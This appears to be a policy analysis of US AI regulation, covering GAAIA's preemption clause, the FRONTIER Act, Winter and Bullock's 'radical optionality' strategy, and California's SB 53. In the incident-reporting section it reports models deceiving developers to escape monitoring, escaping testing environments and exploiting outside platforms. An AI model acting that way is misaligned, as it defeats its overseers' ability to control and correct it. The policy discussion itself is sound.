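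Developers would hire their own auditors under GAAIA too, but only from organisations that CAISI had licensed. CAISI would write rules on conflicts of interest and minimum standards for audits, and could revoke licences. The threat of losing a licence would be nearly the only pressure on auditors to do their job well, because the draft also protects them from lawsuits over harm caused by models they have audited. If CAISI rarely revoked licences, GAAIA's auditors could be under less pressure than Illinois's. Bullock worries about implementation because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has shown little interest in AI safety, but he thinks the legal structure is worth having in place for a time when officials take the risks more seriously.

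### What "specifically regulating" would cover

In exchange, GAAIA would block state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. It would exempt generally applicable laws, as well as rules about what happens once a model is deployed. "Development" means what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

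If this covered only the three state frontier AI laws, GAAIA would come close to one-to-one preemption, and Bullock would consider that a very reasonable compromise. He doubts that courts would read it so narrowly. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have to choose between two kinds of test:

- On a facial reading, GAAIA displaces a state law only if the law's own words regulate model development. Bullock gives the example of a federal law on spam email, which displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email.
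- On a functional reading, GAAIA also displaces a law that says it regulates something else but in effect regulates development. Bullock thinks this would include any law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they develop models.

He expects courts to adopt the functional reading, mainly because of *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned slaughterhouses from butchering animals that could not walk, and had also banned the sale of their meat. A federal statute barred states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouse operations. The Supreme Court held that the statute preempted the sales ban too, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. Otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that didn't follow it.

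The case gives Bullock only limited support, because the meat statute displaces any state requirement that adds to or differs from the federal ones and does not contain the word "specifically". Bullock acknowledges that the statutes in his examples are broader than GAAIA. He is probably right that a court would not let a state escape preemption by clever wording, but the court would not necessarily strike down every law that affects training.

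*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a direct reply to Bullock, also objects that he keeps writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". GAAIA defines a model as a set of numerical weights and treats the chatbots and hiring tools companies build on it as separate. Many state laws use "developer" for anyone who builds such a product, and GAAIA expressly preserves laws on products that incorporate a model.

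The disagreement matters little for SB 53, whose main provisions regulate how developers assess frontier models before release. GAAIA could displace that law, according to Bullock, the reply and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). SB 53's duty to report incidents might partly survive, since some incidents happen after deployment.

Texas's TRAIGA bans, among other things, developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Bullock thinks GAAIA would "almost certainly" preempt it, which is too strong for the law as a whole. On its face, the ban is about systems, and *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* notes that Texas's attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. A functional reading could still reach someone who fine-tunes a model to produce such material, because fine-tuning counts as development.

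Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act requires companies that offer chatbots to protect minors and respond to users who mention suicide. It doesn't expressly regulate model development. Bullock says GAAIA might preempt laws like this if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train a model. The reply lists other ways to comply, such as filters, system prompts, parental controls and human review. If those work well enough, GAAIA wouldn't preempt Idaho's law even under Bullock's test.

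The reply is more convincing on Texas and Idaho, but it does not show that GAAIA would replace each state rule it displaces with an equivalent federal one. Its author accepts that the bill would probably also displace some of California's privacy rules on training and parts of AB 2013, the state law that makes developers document their training data. The nearest federal counterpart in the sponsors' summary is a pilot programme to create a template for documenting models and data. That is a poor substitute for a legal duty.

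### The changes Bullock wants

Bullock thinks GAAIA would do more harm than good as drafted. His larger concern is losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when AI will be more capable and the political will to regulate it may be greater. He fears that GAAIA could lock in a 2026 framework "indefinitely". That overstates what the draft does, since the preemption clause expires after three years while the federal rules continue. But Congress can renew the clause. It repeatedly extended the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which also began as a three-year measure, and made it permanent in 2016.

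Above all, he asks for narrower preemption. If the sponsors believe their clause is already one-to-one, he suggests they amend it to say so clearly. He also wants a clear power to make a developer act when an auditor finds its safety measures inadequate. The bill as drafted would let CAISI punish a company for not hiring an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring one. He also asks for stronger whistleblower protection. Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix the audit and whistleblower provisions.

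### Opponents on both sides

Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas at Austin, debated Bullock on preemption at Harvard and Stanford in 2026. In 2025, Frazier and Thierer wrote a guide, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, for the R Street Institute, a think tank that backed the moratorium.

Supporters of early and broad preemption argue that fifty legislatures can damage a national market before Congress sets its own policy. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* warns of a patchwork of more than 1,000 AI-related laws that would make American companies less competitive with China. It also predicts that states will exploit the exemption for generally applicable laws by regulating AI without naming it. On this view, even a five-year ban is worthwhile because it gives Congress time to agree on an approach with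 the states.

The figure of 1,000 must be mostly bills, since states enact far fewer AI laws than that, though the argument does not depend on the number. Bullock accepts that early regulation of a new technology can be hard to undo, and that this is a reason to preempt early. But he argues that the state laws in force so far impose no significant burden, and that when a state passes a bad law, as Colorado did, it strengthens the case for preempting that kind of law. Colorado has since replaced its law, so states can correct some mistakes themselves, although xAI's lawsuit and federal pressure may have helped.

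GAAIA's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but they offer federal rules in return for preemption. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promises developers "a single, clear national standard". Bullock wants one too, but he and the sponsors disagree about how many other state laws Congress should preempt.

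Others want to keep the states' powers intact. Public Citizen dismissed the Blackburn compromise in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) because it would still have preempted state regulation. Labour unions and consumer advocates attacked GAAIA, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Center for American Progress (2025) wants states to be free to go further against new harms, but its minimum conditions are close to Bullock's. It calls for long deliberation, and for enforceable federal protections in exchange for any limit on the states.

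Bullock has some sympathy with these critics but thinks defeating GAAIA is not enough. The House Democrats' AI commission complained that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock asks which bill does, since most federal alternatives are much weaker. If Congress does nothing, the states keep their powers, but the executive branch also continues to improvise as it did with Fable 5.

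### Where GAAIA stands

Obernolte and Trahan do not appear to have introduced GAAIA as a whole. On July 23, 2026, they and four colleagues introduced a revised version of its frontier AI provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Whitford (2026) reported in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* that the new bill takes account of critics who thought GAAIA's preemption too broad. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill would displace state laws that impose new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on AI developers, and would leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. This is nearly the one-to-one trade that Bullock had asked for.

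The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which fills the gap that the Fable 5 order exposed. Its audit provisions are more mixed. Licensed auditors assess the safety measures only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The regulator must write rules on when a developer has to take corrective action, which partly answers Bullock's complaint about enforcement. For smaller frontier developers, the bill stays close to the Illinois model he criticised and requires only an annual check that they are following their own framework, done by a competent auditor whom they may pay.

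The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed it as pending in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills to clear committee had reached the House floor. As of early December, the House does not appear to have voted on the FRONTIER Act. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

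## Building the government's capacity before regulating heavily

Bullock opposes broad preemption partly because it takes away options that governments may want later. Radical optionality, the strategy he proposes with Winter, applies the same reasoning to AI policy as a whole. They argue that before regulating heavily, governments should gather information, hire experts and acquire the legal powers they may need.

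### The argument for radical optionality

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how society should manage them.
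- A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

Detailed rules written now would probably be the wrong ones because the dangers are still uncertain, but preparing to regulate takes too long to put off. Someone who thinks the dangers are already clear might favor regulating today, while someone who thinks an agency can find its experts in a few months might favor waiting.

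The essay does not defend the ten-year claim. In *AI Governance Needs Radical Optionality*, a shorter article for AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that transformative AI is possible within about 15 years. He thinks "even a small chance" is enough for the argument to work.

### Rival approaches

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which the government enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards but does little else. Winter and Bullock have some sympathy with this view. They think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. But nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, and if AI becomes comparably important to the military, the government will intervene whatever libertarians prefer. An unprepared government is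 likely to intervene badly.

The precautionary principle favors earlier regulation. In its strictest form, it prohibits anything that might be dangerous until the developer proves it safe. Winter and Bullock reject this version because regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses. They object less to the European Union's version, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

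Supporters of anticipatory governance are more optimistic about regulators and want governments to predict where a technology is going and write the rules in advance. Winter and Bullock think governments have been terrible at this. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which they discuss further in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an earlier LawAI paper. Congress expected digital audio tape to become common, so it added a royalty to the price of digital recorders. But the Act's definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. Digital tape never became popular, and when the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the player.

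The paper calls this "misspecification", which happens when a rule relies on a stand-in for what lawmakers care about and the stand-in stops working. That is a good reason to be careful with definitions but a weaker reason to wait, because lawmakers can also misspecify rules for technologies they have had years to study. They did so with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, another of the paper's examples. Congress wrote the Act's main provision in 1996, when computers were already familiar, and on a literal reading it made sharing a password a crime.

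### How much to spend

The word "radical" refers to the scale of the effort. In a pre-publication copy of the essay, Winter and Bullock wrote that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on optionality. They also wrote that governments should be "not at all concerned" with the financial cost of measures likely to do good on balance. The published essay, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 456*, uses "extraordinary" instead of "almost unlimited" and "not much concerned" instead of "not at all concerned".

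In the earlier copy, Winter and Bullock write that even if there is a 95% chance that a measure wastes its money, a 5% chance of some positive impact on such an important invention would justify the cost "a thousand times over".

Suppose a measure costs C, brings a benefit B in the 5% of cases where it works, and does harm H in the other 95%. It is worth having if

0.05 × B > C + 0.95 × H.

Winter and Bullock's example assumes that H is zero, so a failed measure only wastes money. Even then, an expected return of a thousand times the cost requires B to be 20,000 times C. A $100 million programme would have to produce $2 trillion in benefits if it worked. A programme that averted a catastrophe could do that, but "some positive impact" could also mean a much smaller benefit.

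If a measure does harm when it fails, harm one-nineteenth as large as the benefit of success is enough to cancel the expected gain, even if the measure is free. The stakes that make a small chance of success so valuable also make a small chance of harm serious. Winter and Bullock make much the same point in their reply to the argument from extinction, and they do tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures.

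The 5% calculation also does not rank one good measure against another. This matters little for money, since a rich country can fund a larger AI institute without giving up much. Political capital is scarcer, because Congress passes few laws and a fight over one AI bill can use up the time and goodwill that another needs. The calculation makes a good case for spending far more than governments do now, but not for spending almost without limit.

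### Information from AI companies

Winter and Bullock's first priority is information, which they want developers to disclose in two ways. Reporting requirements would cover sensitive information, such as trade secrets and security details, which would do damage if published and so would go only to a government agency. Transparency requirements would make developers publish the rest, so that academics, civil society groups and rival companies can help the government analyze it.

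Support for light disclosure rules extends well beyond people who worry about catastrophic risk. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure rather than imposing technical requirements or approval before release.

They would base federal reporting on the rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's 2023 order and abandoned after President Trump revoked the order. The proposed rule covered safety test results and the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

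According to Winter and Bullock, no company the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes. They describe the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. This description leaves out the work of preparing the reports, but much of the content would have come from tests the companies were running anyway.

Audits would come next. An auditor would check whether a company's safety plan is good enough and whether the company follows it. Winter and Bullock concede that audits burden companies more than disclosure does, but note that some leading AI companies have asked for auditing requirements.

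### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about dangers that a company does not report. California already protects workers who report violations of the law, and SB 53 adds protection for disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing that risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law's definition of catastrophic risk sets too high a standard for an employee to meet. A company that violates the whistleblower protections faces a penalty of $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

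Winter and Bullock want Congress to pass Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect people who warn a government agency about dangers even when no law has been broken. Other industries have similar rules. The Federal Railroad Safety Act, for example, protects anyone who reports a "hazardous safety or security condition". For AI, Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They think a company could probably have released a model like that to the public without warning and without breaking any law, although the release might have done great harm.

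They admit that companies would face some frivolous lawsuits, and that overly broad protection could help employees take trade secrets when they leave. Sending disclosures to an agency that can handle them securely reduces the risk to trade secrets.

### California's incident reports

Winter and Bullock would rather the federal government handle reporting, because most states cannot store sensitive information securely or do much with it. But no federal reporting law exists, and in October 2026 Bullock proposed changes to California's in *Recommended Amendments to California’s AI Incident Reporting Provisions*.

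SB 53, as enacted in 2025, defines reportable incidents narrowly. It counts the theft of model weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The California governor's announcement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Developers would probably not have to report many such incidents if nobody was hurt.

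The reports may also be hard to use. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a developer must keep. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and LawAI wants the office to have access to more expertise. The office will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

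SB 53 already has a provision that fits Winter and Bullock's preference for federal reporting. It lets the office designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's, which companies could then follow instead, according to the text at Counsel Stack.

State policy has since moved beyond information-gathering. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, would widen incident reporting and let the state set baseline safety standards, order the emergency shutdown of a model, and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

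Winter and Bullock favour measures like wider reporting, but the other recommendations are substantive regulation. In April they argued that even people who want stricter rules should support their measures, because these had a more realistic chance of becoming law than an international ban on frontier AI development or a halt to data centre construction. The governor has proposed neither of those, but the recommendations suggest that stricter rules have a better chance of becoming law than they did in April.

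### Security, testing and staff

A company that finds a dangerous capability in a new model can delay the release, unless someone has already stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock therefore want the federal government to write voluntary security standards for the whole process of developing frontier AI, and to make compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts. The Department of Defense does something similar with its contractors through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. The government can also share intelligence about foreign hackers that companies cannot collect themselves.

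On testing, Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish CAISI in law with more money and a wider mandate. They also want subsidies for independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Almost everyone says they support more testing, but Winter and Bullock note that people in Washington see bills to require it, such as one from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, as symbolic, with no serious chance of passing.

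They think hiring is the most important of their measures. Agencies need people who understand frontier models, and private companies pay such people many times a government salary. The UK's AI Security Institute, which they regard as the best in the world, has roughly ten times CAISI's funding, and they think even that is far too little. More money would help, but the American hiring process is also slow and outdated. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts that the government could call on in an emergency.

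The essay does not discuss an obvious difficulty with a reserve corps, which is that many of the best-qualified experts work for the companies the government would be regulating. Those companies would need them most in the same emergency that led the government to call them up.

### Defining a frontier model

Rules for frontier models need a definition of "frontier model", and the definition can go out of date quickly. Most definitions use training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a LawAI paper, Bullock and his colleagues point out that compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, which is a stand-in for how dangerous it is. As developers learn to train capable models with less compute, a fixed threshold misses more of them.

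The April essay uses SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, as an example of the problem. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a state-of-the-art reasoning model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. The law would not have covered R1, and California would have needed a new statute to change the $100 million threshold.

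R1 would have fallen below the bill's compute threshold as well as its cost threshold, so the example is more complicated than the essay suggests. As the earlier paper explains, the final bill covered a model only if its training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations. Training on that scale already cost more than $100 million, so a $6 million run would have missed both thresholds. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but the cost threshold was fixed, so the agency could not have extended the bill to a model as cheap as DeepSeek's. Winter and Bullock are therefore right about the danger of putting a number in a statute.

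Earlier versions were more flexible. One covered any model likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, no matter how little compute it used. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure startups.

They would usually let an agency write the definition and keep it current. The earlier paper also describes a compromise in which the legislature sets a broad definition and an agency adds the technical details. But agency definitions have less democratic legitimacy than statutory ones and are easier to challenge in court, especially now that *Chevron* deference is gone.

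A more flexible threshold may not be enough. Companies also improve their models by having them reason for longer when they answer, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this threatens any rule tied to the scale of a model's initial training. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, rather than the models themselves. Winter and Bullock see a similar problem in the EU's AI Act. A regulator can update much of the Act's definition, but the definition must still focus on models, so it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

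### Objections and replies

Regulators with more power may use it too soon or too often. Winter and Bullock reply that they are mostly proposing ways for the government to learn, not powers that "lend themselves to abuse", and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. Clark agrees with all their recommendations but doubts this reply, because a determined government can stretch a power well beyond what its drafters intended. He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which these measures would cover, so he has an interest in limits on government power.

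The use of export controls against Fable 5 supports Clark's doubt, but also Winter and Bullock's view that a government without better tools will use blunt ones. Bullock concedes in his July article that he cannot promise nobody will abuse the new powers.

Flexibility can also weaken democratic control. An agency can act faster if it skips public consultation, and it can update rules without a vote in Congress. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the trade-off, but argue that an unprepared government is more likely to do something seriously undemocratic in a crisis, such as taking over AI development in secret. They rely on Congress and the White House to keep agencies accountable, but White House oversight is little help if the president is misusing the agency. A reader of Bullock's article added that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president,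 which makes it harder to build an expert staff there.

Winter and Bullock take the danger of concentrated power most seriously, because a government could use its control over AI to entrench itself or punish opponents. They therefore do not recommend expanding emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act, even though the executive would need to act fast in many disaster scenarios and such powers might be necessary in a real emergency. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using wartime powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

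One of their remedies is to require officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This would not help if the government first changed the law, or if the law already allowed the abuse.

Others think private organisations could do most of the regulating. Dean Ball has proposed a system of private regulators, as have Gillian Hadfield and Clark. Winter and Bullock like much of both proposals, and in principle they support bills that create independent organisations to verify AI safety. California has since passed one, SB 813. But both proposals need a capable government office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones. A group of companies also cannot force a competitor to follow its standards. These are convincing arguments against relying on private governance alone, though they do not show how large the government office has to be.

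Critics who want strict rules soon may find the strategy too convenient for the AI industry, a concern Bullock discussed on Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. The industry's relaxed response to the Commerce rule could mean that the measures are as cheap as Winter and Bullock claim, or that they would not change much. Alan Rozenshtein also interviewed Winter and Bullock for Lawfare's podcast episode *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026), but he is not an independent critic because he is a visiting senior fellow at LawAI.

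Winter and Bullock also don't say when the government should move from preparing to regulating. They suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a specified condition occurs, but they don't specify one. Without a condition agreed in advance, a company can keep arguing that it is too early to regulate, while an official can claim at any time that the emergency has arrived.
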